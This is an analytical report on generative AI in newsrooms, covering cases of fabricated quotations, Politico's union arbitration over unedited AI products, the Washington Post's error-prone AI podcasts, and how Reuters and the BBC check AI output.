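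Vandermeersch said he had summarised reports with AI tools, trusted the summaries and turned what should have been paraphrases into quotations. A writer he misquoted disputes this explanation in Columbia Journalism Review's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026). The writer searched for a statement that Vandermeersch could have been paraphrasing and found none. Vandermeersch had also attributed quotations to eight people from a single online issue of the magazine, and none of those people appeared in it. Searching the issue for their names would have exposed the problem without any need to compare wording.

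Briefly's *Senior European journalist suspended over AI-generated quotes* quotes Vandermeersch's admission that he had repeatedly warned colleagues about this very mistake, because language models produce "irresistible quotes". Late in 2025 he noticed AI-generated quotations in two of his articles and left them uncorrected, according to Tobitt. He should then have rechecked everything else he had written the same way. An editor who knew about the two articles could have insisted on it, but Vandermeersch worked alone, so the decision was left to him even though a review would embarrass him.

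### Why invented experts last longer

AI-generated misinformation went unnoticed for months at El Espectador, a Colombian daily, Claudia Báez told CNTI. The newspaper published dozens of articles quoting experts and universities that do not exist, according to Ground News' *Scandal in El Espectador Reveals Risks of Publishing Ai-Generated Articles*, a summary of a report in the magazine Merca2.0. El Espectador parted ways with the articles' author after an internal audit in late 2025.

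The newspaper had editors who were supposed to prevent this. In a declaration about how it ensures accuracy, El Espectador (2024) described a hierarchy in which journalists answer to a section editor, under an editor-in-chief and a general director. An editor who had looked up one of the universities would have found that it didn't exist. But few editors look up a university when a colleague appears to have interviewed somebody there, and each article that passes without trouble gives them less reason to start.

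Newspapers rely heavily on complaints to find their errors, so it probably also mattered who was quoted. Poilievre is a party leader whose speeches are public, and the people Vandermeersch misquoted could say that they had never spoken the words. An invented professor at an invented university cannot complain, so a newspaper that relies on complaints will tend to discover its most thoroughly fabricated stories late or never.

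Checking for made-up sources takes little judgement. Somebody on the desk could pick a few quoted experts each week, preferably ones the newspaper has never quoted before, and phone or email them. This would work equally well against a reporter who makes up sources without AI.

### Seven stories in a day at Fortune

Nick Lichtenberg, an editor at the American business magazine Fortune, uses AI with his employer's approval. The Wall Street Journal described his methods in a report quoted in Slashdot's *Will 'AI-Assisted' Journalists Bring Errors and Retractions?* He has produced more than 600 AI-assisted stories, including seven in one day in February 2026. AI-assisted stories, most of them his, brought in nearly 20% of Fortune's web traffic in the second half of 2025.

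Sometimes Lichtenberg uploads a press release or an analyst's note and has a tool turn it into an article. At other times he thinks of a headline and asks Perplexity or NotebookLM to write a draft based on it. He edits the draft, checks it against the original documents, contacts companies for comment and publishes it. He admits that the process is less thorough than a magazine fact-checker's.

A reporter who writes seven stories in an eight-hour day has about 69 minutes for each. One story, about Disney's new chief executive, took ten minutes to get online. That may be enough time to compare a short article with one press release, but not to find out whether the release is true or what the company left out.

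When Lichtenberg starts from a document, he takes less risk than the Times's bureau chief, because he has the source in front of him before the AI writes anything. Starting from a headline is riskier because the tool then searches for material to fit an angle he has already chosen.

Fortune approves of Lichtenberg's use of AI, but as the Journal describes it, he alone writes the prompt, checks the draft and publishes the story. Because of the approval, his colleagues know how he works, so if one story turned out to contain an invented quotation, they would know which others to reread. Readers know less, because his stories only sometimes disclose the AI and he no longer usually shares the byline with "Fortune Intelligence". He now usually signs alone because he feels the work is mostly his.

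His output is large enough to test. Even if only one story in 100 contained a serious error, 600 stories would contain six. Fortune could have someone check a random sample of his stories against their sources, and do the same for a sample by colleagues who don't use AI. Counting published corrections would take less work, but it would make the stories readers examine least look more accurate than they are.

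### Different rules for similar conduct

In August 2026, two financial newspapers reacted in opposite ways to columns by outside contributors who had used AI. The Financial Times put a notice on a column about tariffs by Ricardo Hausmann, a Harvard professor, because he had used AI to condense a longer draft and the newspaper's code bans AI from the writing process. Less than two weeks later, The Wall Street Journal defended a column about government bonds by Stanley Druckenmiller, a hedge fund billionaire, who said "of course I used AI" but denied that it had written the whole column. Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text, rated Hausmann's column 79% AI and Druckenmiller's 100%.

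Australian publications have differed just as much:

| Publication | What the AI did, by the writer's or publisher's account | What the publication did |
|---|---|---|
| Financial Times | Condensed the writer's longer draft | Kept the column and added a notice |
| The Wall Street Journal | Helped write the column; the writer rejected some suggestions | Defended it |
| Sydney Morning Herald | Produced early drafts from 40,000 words of the writer's own material | Removed the article |
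| Crikey | Proofread, suggested subheadings and some phrasing | Removed the article and three earlier ones |
| Marie Claire Australia | Refined the wording, and left a stray AI comment in the text | Removed the article but found no breach of its rules |

*Cases from March to August 2026, as Tobitt describes them.*

Crikey removed four articles over a writer's use of AI that may have been the lightest in the table. Its editor-in-chief, Sophie Black, admitted that nobody had sent the writer the guidelines beforehand.

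The Journal's opinion editor, Paul Gigot, asks whether a column reflects the author's original argument and whether the author has the standing to make it. This is a reasonable test for opinions. Druckenmiller knows his own views best, so he can check whether a draft expresses them by reading it carefully. But he can't verify the column's facts that way, including any figures an AI tool supplied.

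Some critics would reject the test even for opinions. When the Colombian columnist Felipe Zuleta signed an AI-generated column in June, one critic called it a refusal to think for oneself, according to Publimetro Colombia's *Críticas a Felipe Zuleta por publicar como columna un texto generado* (2026). Druckenmiller compares AI to a calculator, but AI, unlike a calculator, can suggest the argument itself, so a columnist who works out his view by writing may approve an argument he would not have reached himself.

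A ban like the Financial Times's saves editors from deciding how much AI is too much. But it also prohibits harmless uses, and it works only if somebody finds out when a writer breaks it. The Financial Times learned about Hausmann's draft after publication. Crikey's writer confirmed that she had used AI and lost four articles, so the next contributor may say nothing.

The rules can also depend on who is using the tool. On 12 May, less than two weeks after the Poilievre correction, the Times emailed its freelancers that they must not submit anything that AI tools had generated, modified or enhanced. Pugliese published the email in *NYT just sent a memo to all freelancers*. The newspaper called it a "periodic reminder", and a spokesperson told Setty that it had nothing to do with recent events. The Times can supervise its staff more closely than its freelancers, which might justify a stricter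 rule for freelancers, although the false quotation came from a bureau chief.

Penalties also vary. In March the Times stopped working with Alex Preston, a freelance critic, after an AI tool put material from a Guardian review into his own. The technology site Ars Technica fired its senior AI reporter, Benj Edwards, over AI-fabricated quotations in an article he co-wrote, according to the OECD's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI-Generated Fabricated Quotes Published* (2026). Cyca thinks the Times treated its bureau chief far more gently and argues that newspapers should punish careless use of AI as seriously as any other fabrication. But a reporter who trusts a tool, unlike one who makes up a quotation, does not know the quotation is false. Treating them alike would give reporters a strong reason to be careful, but also to hide a mistake they discover later, as Vandermeersch did.

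### How common is undisclosed use?

The best measurement of AI use in newspapers comes from Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*. They ran 186,507 articles from 1,528 newspapers, published online between June and September 2025, through the AI-text detector Pangram. It flagged 9.1% of the articles as at least partly AI-generated. The share was 1.7% at newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones.

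The researchers then read 200 of the flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that only seven disclosed AI use. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public AI policy. Two had banned AI, and Pangram had flagged an article in each.

These figures don't isolate reporters who use AI privately. Pangram can't detect whether an editor knew, or whether AI wrote the story or only shortened it, as in Hausmann's case. At Advance, which owns Cleveland.com, it flagged 81% of weather stories, but the company openly automates some of those. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes Pangram.

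To estimate how often Pangram wrongly flags human writing, the researchers ran it on 5,029 opinion articles published before December 2022, when almost nobody was writing with ChatGPT. It flagged five, or 0.1%. If the error rate is the same for news, people wrote about 190 of the roughly 17,000 flagged articles in the large sample, too few to change the total much. But at the Times, the Journal and The Washington Post, Pangram flagged only 0.71% of news articles, so about one flag in seven would be false (0.1 ÷ 0.71). An editor there should not discipline a reporter because of a flag alone.

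Opinion articles at those three newspapers were 6.4 times as likely as news articles to be flagged. Most writers of the flagged opinion articles were occasional contributors, such as politicians and executives, while veteran columnists had almost no flagged articles. Contributors write outside the newsroom, so an editor usually sees only what they send in.

Some newsrooms have given their staff no rules on using AI. In a late-2024 survey by the Thomson Reuters Foundation, the news company's charitable arm, about 80% of journalists in the Global South reported having no AI policy. Without one, a reporter who mentions using AI can't know whether it counts as good practice or misconduct. At Listín Diario in the Dominican Republic, editors noticed that their reporters' writing style was changing, but people seemed embarrassed to talk about AI. Its use was "like an open secret", Yadimir Crespo,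 who coordinates the newspaper's investigative unit, told LatAm Journalism Review for *How legacy news organizations in Latin America are building AI policies*.

### Why a list of scandals gives no error rate

Tobitt's list of AI scandals is long and growing, but it doesn't give an error rate because it omits the number of stories made with AI. It includes only faults that somebody noticed, traced to AI and made public. If an editor deletes an invented quotation before publication, the case never reaches the list, so the list contains only cases in which the check failed. Well-known newspapers also have more readers like Iris, so their faults may be more likely to be noticed.

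Russell and colleagues' audit suggests how much such a list could leave out. They checked 100 articles that Pangram had labelled fully AI-generated and found at least one hallucinated claim in 41 of them, compared with five of 100 labelled human-written. About 9,800 articles in the large sample had the AI label. If the 100 were typical, about 4,000 articles from a single summer contained a hallucinated claim, and almost none of them caused a scandal.

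AI may not have caused the whole difference between 41 and five, because flagged articles come more often from small newspapers, which may have fewer editors, and they cover different subjects. Van den Bos's count of 15 posts in 53 gives a rate, but only for one writer, and nobody knows how many of the 53 he wrote with AI. To calculate its own rate from a random sample, a newsroom would need its reporters to say which stories they had made with AI.

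## Politico and The Washington Post: AI products launched outside the editing process

Politico and The Washington Post released AI-written news that no editor had read. Product and engineering teams had built the tools and sent the output to readers outside the editing process, whereas a reporter who consults a chatbot in private still files her story to an editor. Journalists at both companies found errors and objected. Politico's journalists used an AI clause in their union contract to get two products shut down, while the Post kept its product running.

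### What Politico had agreed to

Politico covers American politics and belongs to the German publisher Axel Springer. Its journalists and those of its sister publication, E&E News, formed a union called the PEN Guild in 2021. They bargained for 20 months before reaching a tentative first contract, according to The NewsGuild's *POLITICO and E&E News staffers ink first contract*. The signed contract runs from 1 February 2024 to 31 January 2027 (Washington-Baltimore News Guild, 2024).

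The article on AI opens by conceding that Politico "may adopt new AI technology". The company must give the union 60 days' notice of any new AI that will "materially and substantively impact" members' duties, and must bargain over the effects if the union asks. If the two sides don't agree in that time, Politico may carry out its final proposal anyway. As with McClatchy's notice clauses, the union can delay a tool but not forbid it. (Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026) describes the disputed tools as introduced without the union's permission, but Politico never needed permission.)

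The article also requires Politico and its employees to follow the company's standards of journalistic ethics and "involve human oversight" when they use AI to assist in newsgathering. This duty remains even after sixty days of bargaining. But the contract doesn't define oversight or specify who must provide it.

Politico's contract does give examples of newsgathering: the "collection, organization, recording or maintenance of information". The same words appear in proposals that two other NewsGuild units, one of them at the Associated Press, made to their employers in 2023. Poynter (2023) reported that those units wanted to limit AI to such tasks and ban it from editorial work altogether. Politico's contract includes the list but not the ban, and uses the list to describe which uses of AI need oversight rather than to limit what AI can do. This left room to argue that AI writing for readers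 needed no oversight.

### Two products without an editor

In August 2024, during the Democratic National Convention, Politico's home page began to display AI-written "Live Summaries". Futurism reported that the editorial staff had one hour's warning. Politico used the feature again for the vice-presidential debate that autumn. One summary contained the phrase "criminal migrants", which Politico's stylebook bars, and credited political actions to the wrong people. Someone then removed the errors without following the usual corrections procedure, according to The NewsGuild's *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO's AI Violations* (2025).

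Accounts differ on whether editors oversaw the summaries. The union says nobody edited them. MediaPost's *AI Fail* describes the tool as subject to editorial control, but so fast that editors could barely keep up. Both accounts could be true if editors acted as humans on the loop, reading the summaries only once they were online. Checking them afterward is a weak safeguard during a live event, when many people read a summary within minutes of publication.

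The second product, the Report-Builder, went live in March 2025. Politico made it with the company Capitol AI for subscribers to Politico Pro, who pay premium rates for detailed policy news. A subscriber entered a question and, without an editor seeing it first, received a branded report of about 500 words with a headline and citations to Politico journalists' articles.

Staff members tested the Report-Builder with trick questions about what two nonexistent groups, the Basket Weavers Guild and the League of Left-Handed Plumbers, were lobbying Congress about. Tani (2025) reports in *Politico's AI tool spits out made-up slop, union says* that the tool described the basket weavers as worried about a data privacy proposal and the plumbers as supporting a bill on untaxed tips. A subscriber could easily ask about a nonexistent group by accident if they got the name of a real one slightly wrong.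 A human researcher would report finding nothing under that name, whereas the Report-Builder linked the invented groups to real legislation.

Another report mentioned "the potential overturning of Roe v. Wade", the Supreme Court's abortion ruling, although the court had overturned it in 2022 and Politico itself had broken the news that this was coming. The archive holds many articles from before the decision that correctly call the overturning a possibility, and the tool may have summarised them without regard to their dates. Politico's product team later corrected the error.

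### "Outside the newsroom"

The union says it first filed grievances over the two products in August 2024, but that date can only apply to the convention summaries. The dispute over both products went to an arbitrator, a private judge whose decision binds both sides, on 11 July 2025. Nieman Lab, which covers the news industry, obtained the hearing transcript.

*Politico editors say AI tests shouldn't be held to editorial standards* (Roush, 2025) quotes a report on testimony by Joe Schatz, Politico's deputy editor-in-chief, who appeared for management. Asked whether he would publish some of the Report-Builder's faulty output as articles, Schatz said no, because it did "not reflect reality". But he argued that the tool sat "outside the newsroom", and so wasn't subject to its standards, because product and engineering teams had built it and editorial staff didn't review what the tool produced.

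This is partly circular, because the lack of review doesn't show that review isn't required. Management's comparison of the tool with a search engine was a better argument. Editors don't check each page of search results, and Politico told users prominently that the Report-Builder was still in beta, or a test version. However, a search engine for Politico's archive would show articles that journalists had written and editors had approved, while the Report-Builder generated new sentences that appeared under Politico's name. A beta label warns subscribers that a report may contain errors, but they still have to find those errors themselves.

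The contract's wording didn't help management much either. The oversight clause covers AI used "by POLITICO or its employees", so it shouldn't matter which department built the tool. Management could more plausibly argue that the Report-Builder wasn't newsgathering, since subscribers used it for their own research. But the contract lists organising information as an example of newsgathering, and a tool that condenses an archive into 500 words does that.

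On 26 November 2025 the arbitrator ruled for the union. Most public information about his reasoning comes from the union's side, chiefly The NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025). It reports that he found Politico had not given the union proper notice of either product or a chance to bargain. It also reports his findings that the summaries had appeared without human editing, outside the normal content system, and that the reports contained misinterpretations that would not meet newsroom standards. Techdirt's *Politico's Union Journalists Win Key Ruling In Battle Against Lazy, Undercooked AI* quotes him as calling some of the Report-Builder's material "erroneous and even absurd".

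Management had asked the arbitrator to judge the products as experiments, but he judged them by accuracy and accountability. By this measure, he wrote, AI, "as used in these instances, cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output". He conceded that AI is better if the goal is speed. He must also have accepted that the products affected journalists' duties, since the notice clause applies only to tools that do. The union's lawyer, Amos Laor, argues that journalists depend on their reputation to do their jobs, and the reports cited articles published under their bylines.

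Politico's leaders did not publicly dispute the findings. In a statement to staff, the chief executive, Goli Sheikholeslami, and the global editor-in-chief, John Harris, said that they respected the decision and that the company "must adapt quickly" to changes in the media. *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published 'glaring errors'* (Ponsford, 2025) reproduces the statement in full.

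### How far the ruling reaches

The arbitrator applied one contract to two products. Union lawyers elsewhere will surely cite his decision, but an arbitrator reading a different contract doesn't have to follow it. Politico's contract did not allow him to add to its terms, so he could not have written a general rule for AI in newsrooms.

The ruling also doesn't define how much review counts as oversight. Both products failed because the arbitrator found they had no review at all. Suppose Politico had brought back the summaries with an editor who glanced at each one for ten seconds, too little time to read it, or an engineer who read one in twenty and might not recognise a breach of the stylebook. A human would have been involved in both cases, but the ruling would give a future arbitrator little help in deciding whether that was enough.

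The words "yet" and "in these instances" limit the ruling further. If a newer model made very few errors, an arbitrator might judge it more favourably against human work. Politico would still have to give notice and provide oversight, because the contract requires both regardless of the error rate.

After the two sides negotiated over the consequences, Politico agreed in May 2026 to shut down the Report-Builder and never revive the Live Summaries, according to The NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*. Under the contract's wording, Politico could presumably have given 60 days' notice, bargained and relaunched both tools with editors checking the output. Checking the summaries would have been feasible because all readers saw the same text. It would have spoiled the Report-Builder, though, because subscribers wanted instant answers and would have had to wait for an editor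 to read them.

Enforcing the contract was slow. The ruling came 15 months after the convention, and the agreement to close the products came six months after that. The union's pending complaint about the summaries did not stop Politico from launching the Report-Builder.

### The Washington Post's personal podcasts

On 10 December 2025, two weeks after the Politico ruling, The Washington Post announced Your Personal Podcast. In *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI*, Chappell (2025) likens it to an audio news feed. Users of the Post's app choose the topics, episode length and AI hosts, which say "um" and pause like real podcasters. AI writes the script from the newspaper's journalism.

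Within 48 hours, staff had noticed mispronounced words, invented quotations and quotations credited to the wrong person. Sometimes the hosts presented a source's opinion as the Post's own position. This is worse than the attribution drift that Hagar and colleagues found in document summaries, because it commits the newspaper to a side. Four people described these errors to Max Tani of the news site Semafor. His article *Washington Post's AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes* (2025) also quotes Karen Pensiero, the Post's head of standards, who told colleagues the errors were "frustrating for all of us". Another editor wrote that the Post should pull the tool immediately.

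The company knew about the problem before the launch. Its testers had rated scripts in three rounds, and the newsroom sorted them into publishable and not publishable. Tani (2025), in *'Iterate through'*, cites an internal review showing that between 68% and 84% failed in each round. The review concluded that more small changes to the prompt were unlikely to help much and might introduce new risks.

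These figures probably overstate how many scripts contained a serious error, since the testers were told to fail a script when in doubt. But even if half of the failures in the best round were overcautious, 34% of scripts would still have been unpublishable, and someone who listened every weekday would have heard one or two of them a week (5 × 0.34 = 1.7).

The product review team recommended releasing the podcasts, labeling them as a work in progress, and working with the newsroom to "iterate through the remaining issues" after launch. The chief technology officer, Vineet Khosla, and the head of product, Bailey Kattleman, announced the launch to staff. Tani does not identify who gave the final approval.

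The Post's defence resembled Politico's. A spokesperson said the company designs, develops and beta-tests digital products, then launches only those that "prove to be successful for the customer". By that definition, the podcasts had not launched, although people could already listen to them. The Post said it would continue with the podcasts, according to TheWrap's *Washington Post Stands Behind AI Podcast Plan Despite Staff Outcry*. It was still experimenting with personalised podcasts in May 2026, when Khosla discussed them in Me, Myself, and AI's *Behind the AI in the Newsroom* (2026).

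Adding an editor would not have fixed this product. If 10,000 people each requested a different five-minute episode, listening to every episode once would take 833 hours, a full working day for 104 editors. Personalisation also makes errors harder to find afterwards, because an episode might have only one listener, who may be distracted by driving. To correct an error, the Post would have to work out who had heard it.

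Editors could instead approve one short script for each news story and let the software choose which scripts each listener hears and in what order. Each script would need checking only once, however many people heard it. The software could still mislead listeners by what it left out, and the result would be somewhat less personalized, but the software would have far fewer chances to invent a quotation.

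### Why the newsroom's checks did not apply

Both companies kept their editing rules. A newspaper enforces such rules partly through its content management system, the software in which reporters write stories and editors approve them. An article normally can't go online until someone with the right permission publishes it. But a team that builds a new product may send text straight from a language model to the home page or an app, with no approval step unless somebody thinks to add one. At VG in Norway, by contrast, a journalist checks the AI's headline suggestions before readers see them.

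Product teams also have a different idea of when something is ready. They often release an early version, watch how people use it and fix what goes wrong. This is sensible for a badly placed button, which does little harm before it is fixed, but a false quotation harms the person misquoted as soon as people hear it. In TheWrap's *After a Rocky Year, Newsrooms Push Deeper Into AI*, Jonathan Soma, who teaches data journalism at Columbia University, says that being right nine times out of ten is good enough in the technology world, but in journalism "all we really have is integrity".

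The two groups also measure success differently. Politico said a customisable summary was its subscribers' most requested feature and that they were "thrilled" with the early results. That may be true, and satisfaction is good evidence of demand. But it is poor evidence of accuracy, because a subscriber who doesn't notice an error will be as pleased with a wrong report as with a right one.

Editors as well as engineers bear some of the responsibility, since Schatz and Harris are both editors. Mathias Döpfner, Axel Springer's chief executive, has told staff that they need to explain themselves only if they *didn't* use AI, which puts pressure on every department. But Business Insider, which Axel Springer also owns, had human editors oversee a trial of AI-written stories that began in late 2025. In mid-December Tani counted fewer than a dozen of these stories, one of which had needed a minor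 correction. That is too few to compare error rates, but the trial shows that an owner enthusiastic about AI can still keep editors in the process.

Soma recommends "a really strict evaluations culture", in which newsrooms work out beforehand what might go wrong with a tool and have some means of blocking it. The Post did the first part rather well. Its testers used the newsroom's own standard and found the faults that its journalists later complained about. But the Post launched the tool even though it had failed the test. If the company had agreed in advance that, say, no more than one script in 100 could fail, and had given Pensiero the power to enforce that limit, a failure rate of 68% would have stopped the launch.

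### AI clauses in other union contracts

The Post's journalists belong to the same branch of the NewsGuild as Politico's, but the objections that became public in December were mostly messages on Slack, the company's internal chat system. Managers didn't have to act on those messages, whereas an arbitrator could order Politico's management to honor its contract. Becker and colleagues found enforcement mechanisms in very few newsroom policies, so a clause that a union can take to arbitration is unusually strong.

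Such clauses are spreading. The NewsGuild's president, Jon Schleuss, told the Associated Press in March 2026 that 57 of the union's 283 contracts at American news organisations, or one in five, mentioned AI (Bauder, 2026, *More complex by the day*). By July, the union had between 85 and 90 contracts with explicit AI provisions, he told Axios. The increase may be smaller than it looks, because the second count may include contracts for NewsGuild members outside journalism. Neither figure covers other unions, such as the Writers Guild of America East, which has won a contract at the streaming service CBS News 24/7 that deals with bylines on AI-produced work, according to TheWrap's *AI Arrives at the Newsroom Bargaining Table*.

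A contract that mentions AI may require very little. The NewsGuild's *Guild members are winning strong protections from employer-pushed AI* describes several clauses, and a useful test is whether each would have applied to a tool like the Report-Builder:

| Contract | What it requires | Would it apply to a tool like the Report-Builder? |
|---|---|---|
| Politico | 60 days' notice, bargaining, and human oversight of AI in newsgathering | Yes, the arbitrator ruled |
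| The New Republic | Union members may use generative AI as a complementary tool, but not as the primary tool for creating editorial work | Probably, if the reports count as editorial work |
| Ziff Davis | A clear label on AI content in any publication that carries members' bylines | Yes, if the reports count as part of the publication, but a label would be enough |
| New York Times technology staff | A committee that discusses generative AI up to twice a year | Only as a subject for discussion |

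*The last column is an interpretation of the clauses, except for Politico.*

The New Republic's clause is the strictest on writing because it restricts what AI may do, not just who reviews the result. The magazine also can't use AI to lay off union members, fill vacancies or cut pay. The Ziff Davis clause has the most useful definition because it depends on where the content appears, so the company could not avoid the clause by having engineers build the tool.

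The NewsGuild recommends that contracts require oversight by union members, which is more precise than Politico's "human oversight". This would rule out oversight by an engineer who reads one summary in twenty. The union also has an interest in the requirement because it would protect members' jobs. However, it would not specify how much time members get to check each item. The Poynter Institute's Alex Mahadevan supports rules on human involvement but says they are open to interpretation, for instance when a chatbot answers readers' questions and nobody edits the replies.

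Many managers don't want such clauses. In April 2026 The New York Times' negotiators declined to put the newspaper's own rule on human review into the union contract, Columbia Journalism Review reports. They wanted flexibility as the technology changes. Staff at ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, struck for a day that month, partly over AI. ProPublica's Tyson Evans told Bauder it would be "a mistake to freeze editorial decisions" in a contract that lasts for years.

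Their concern is reasonable for a clause that names particular tools or bans particular tasks, since a model that writes poorly one year may write well the next. It is less convincing for a rule that a journalist must review what the company publishes, because that rule doesn't depend on how good the model is. The Times evidently considers the rule sensible, since it has adopted it as policy.

But a company can change a policy by itself. Under Politico's contract, management may introduce or withdraw an ordinary workplace policy without bargaining after 20 business days' notice, whereas it needs the union's written agreement to change the AI article before the contract expires on 31 January 2027. In the next contract, management and the union could specify who must read an AI product's output and whether that person can stop it from being published.

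## Reuters, the BBC and The Guardian: how an organisation's purpose shapes its use of AI

A union contract can force a company to check what an AI product publishes, but it doesn't explain why one newsroom wants such a product and another refuses to build it. Some researchers look for the answer in institutional logics, the goals and rules that people in an organisation take for granted. At a financial news agency, everyone knows that a correct headline loses much of its value if a rival sent it a minute earlier. At a newspaper known for its writers, it may be just as obvious that the person named in the byline wrote the article. Institutional logics could explain why practice differs even though newsroom policies look alike, a similarity that Becker and colleagues attributed to institutional isomorphism.

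Jalalian Ebrahimi (2026), in *Balancing Automation and Accuracy*, links a market logic to speed at Reuters, a public-value logic to supervised automation at the BBC, and a professional logic to "principled resistance" at The Guardian. He and Erik Bucy, both of Texas Tech University, describe the research for general readers in *As AI reshapes newsrooms, leading media outlets are charting different paths* (listed under Bucy, 2026). They worked from public documents up to the end of 2025, such as AI policies, trial reports and industry presentations.

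The organisations' own statements fit the broad pattern but match some of the study's figures less well. The Guardian has since changed its rule.

### Reuters: a headline in six seconds

Reuters sells news to traders, banks and other media. Sabine Wollrab, its bureau chief for Germany, Austria and Switzerland, says in WAN-IFRA's *From call centres to newsroom tools* (2025) that Reuters wants to be faster because "that's our business model". Its 250 to 300 business journalists publish around 100,000 alerts a month, according to a Reuters bureau chief's interview with three colleagues, reproduced in *From lab to newsroom* (Gupta, 2025). An alert is a headline that reaches customers before there is any article. Older software can produce alerts from structured data such as earnings, but not from an announcement that a chief executive has been fired.

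Reuters built a tool called Fact Genie to process press releases. Software first filters out releases that seem to contain no news. A language model then scans the rest and suggests alerts, taking less than five seconds per document. Jane Barrett, the agency's head of AI strategy, explains in Reuters' *AI and the Future of News* that the tool also highlights the relevant snippets so that a journalist can check them quickly. The journalist decides whether to publish. In the interview that Gupta published, Chris Peters, who edits the agency's fast news, said the goal is to send key alerts within 30 seconds of receiving a release, and that the first often goes out within six.

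Jalalian Ebrahimi's "6–8 s" is therefore close to what Reuters reports, but it describes the fastest alerts, not the usual target. If the scan takes nearly five seconds and the alert goes out after six, the journalist has about one second to check it. Reading a ten-word headline takes two and a half seconds at 240 words a minute. If the alert goes out after eight seconds, she has about three seconds, enough to read the headline once and glance at the highlighted line.

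Sri Prasad, a product manager, gave a slower figure in the same interview, saying the model GPT-4o mini generated alerts in ten seconds. Both figures could be right if the first suggestion appears before the others, or if a journalist sometimes sends the first alert without waiting for the tool. Peters did say his most senior journalists could match the tool's speed on certain tasks.

In a second or two, a journalist who knows the company can notice a wrong name, or a profit that should be a loss. She doesn't have time to read to the ninth paragraph, where the company might disclose that the profit came from selling its headquarters. A check this short can catch a tool that misreads a line, but it is little use when the tool has picked the wrong line or the release itself is misleading. The members of the public whom Irons and colleagues tested took 33 seconds per answer, even with the relevant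 passages in front of them. A specialist should be faster, but she would have to be more than ten times as fast to finish in a second or two.

The number of alerts is less of a problem than the speed customers expect. Spread evenly, 100,000 alerts a month comes to about 17 per journalist per working day, so Reuters journalists could spend longer checking each one if customers would wait.

Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi argue that financial news is a relatively safe place to use AI this way, because traders quickly notice and react to wrong information. That is true of a wrong profit figure, although someone may trade on it before it is corrected. Because traders notice errors, corrections are also a better measure of error here than in most journalism. Reuters could compare the correction rate for alerts that Fact Genie suggested with the rate for alerts journalists wrote themselves, and record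 how many seconds passed between each suggestion and its approval. If journalists approved most suggestions faster than anyone can read them, they would be approving most of them without a proper check.

However, traders can't complain about an alert they never received. Prasad said the filter handles 100,000 releases a day, which would mean more than 20 releases for every alert. No journalist using the tool sees the ones it drops. Alessandra Galloni, the editor-in-chief, told a London conference in March 2026 that Reuters' AI "has real trouble prioritising" company results, as Tobitt (2026) reports in *News agency bosses at Reuters and PA explain differing 'red line'*. Filtering releases is also a kind of prioritising. An editor could find out what the filter misses by reading a random sample of the discarded releases each week.

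Under Galloni's rule, Reuters does not publish without human checks. In a lecture printed in full in radioinfo's *The further news travels from a human reporter, the less people believe* (2026), she described three levels of oversight. Journalists and toolmakers are responsible for daily use. A review committee tracks experimental tools. A governance committee, which she chairs, can pause, change or scrap any tool that falls short. The Washington Post had no similar power to stop its podcasts, or at least nobody used it.

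Reuters tells readers about its use of AI when the AI plays "a foundational or defining role" in published content. It isn't clear whether that covers an alert that a model drafted and a journalist approved in two seconds.

### What Reuters found when it tested its summaries

Reuters has better evidence about a slower tool, which writes the bullet points at the top of news stories. Schulz (2025), in *Iterative AI solution development and evaluation*, reported a test in which three editors assessed AI summaries of 28 stories and compared them with journalists' existing summaries.

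| Editors' verdict | Journalists' summaries | AI, first version | AI, later version (short) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 82% | 91% | 100% |
| Well attributed | 90% | 85% | 91% |
| Complete | 32% | 65% | – |

*Results from Schulz. The journalists' summaries deliberately left out what was in the headline, which partly explains their low score for completeness.*

The later version worked in steps, first picking three topics, then extracting the passage and source for each, writing a long summary and shortening it. A perfect score on a small test is weak evidence that a tool is reliable. If the last round also covered 28 summaries, a tool that got one in ten wrong would have about a 5% chance of getting them all right (0.9²⁸ = 0.05). One editor who tried the tool on live stories found an inaccurate bullet.

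The test undermines the assumption that human work is the standard AI has to reach, since even the first version of the AI was more accurate. The AI's weakness was attribution, and Hagar and colleagues found the same weakness when AI tools worked with documents. An editor with only a minute to check these bullets should use it to check who said what.

Ramachandran reports in *The tools that keep Reuters journalists* that 94% of major stories now have bullet points, up from 33% before the tool. He is Reuters' chief technology officer and is promoting its products, but a count like this is easy to get right.

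How much time such tools save may depend on how thoroughly people check. In the interview that Gupta published, Sagar L, a research manager at the parent company, Thomson Reuters, described a tool that wrote synopses. Junior editors worked faster with it, but senior editors took longer than before because they analysed the AI's choices and reread the original text. The seniors may simply have been doing the check that everyone was supposed to do, so a manager who looked only at time spent could mistakenly conclude that the tool suits juniors best.

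Jalalian Ebrahimi also credits Reuters with a 400% increase in earnings coverage. Ramachandran writes instead that Super Summaries, an AI-assisted format launched in July 2025, has added more than 3,600 companies to that coverage. That would be a 400% increase if Reuters had covered 900 companies before, but he gives no earlier total, so the number of companies is the safer figure. Journalists oversee every item before publication, and users see a notice about the AI, according to *Reuters Super Summaries*, a factsheet from LSEG, the financial data company that distributes the format.

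### The BBC: house style in under five minutes?

The British public pays for the BBC, and its standing depends on impartiality. When the BBC announced public trials of two AI tools in June 2025, it promised that journalists would check everything they produced, according to NewscastStudio's *BBC begins public trials of two generative AI news-workflow tools* (2025).

With At a Glance, a BBC journalist chooses a long article, runs one approved prompt to produce a short bullet-point summary, then reviews and edits the summary before publication. The single prompt is a useful precaution because the BBC can test it once and improve it for everyone, whereas a reporter who writes her own prompt can introduce faults that nobody else will see.

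Style Assist works on stories from the Local Democracy Reporting Service, which the BBC funds and local news organisations provide. A reporter in this service might well cover the council vote on the swimming pool. Her story enters the BBC's content system, a language model trained by the BBC rewrites it in house style, and a senior BBC journalist checks the result for accuracy and clarity. The BBC first tried Style Assist in Wales and the east of England.

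The senior journalist was not at the council meeting, so she can't tell whether the reporter's version is right. She can and should compare it with the model's version, because a change of style easily becomes a change of meaning, for instance when the model shortens a sentence by dropping "the councillor said". Style Assist also makes such changes harder to notice because it is designed to produce text in house style, which journalists read less carefully, as Sorrentino and colleagues warned.

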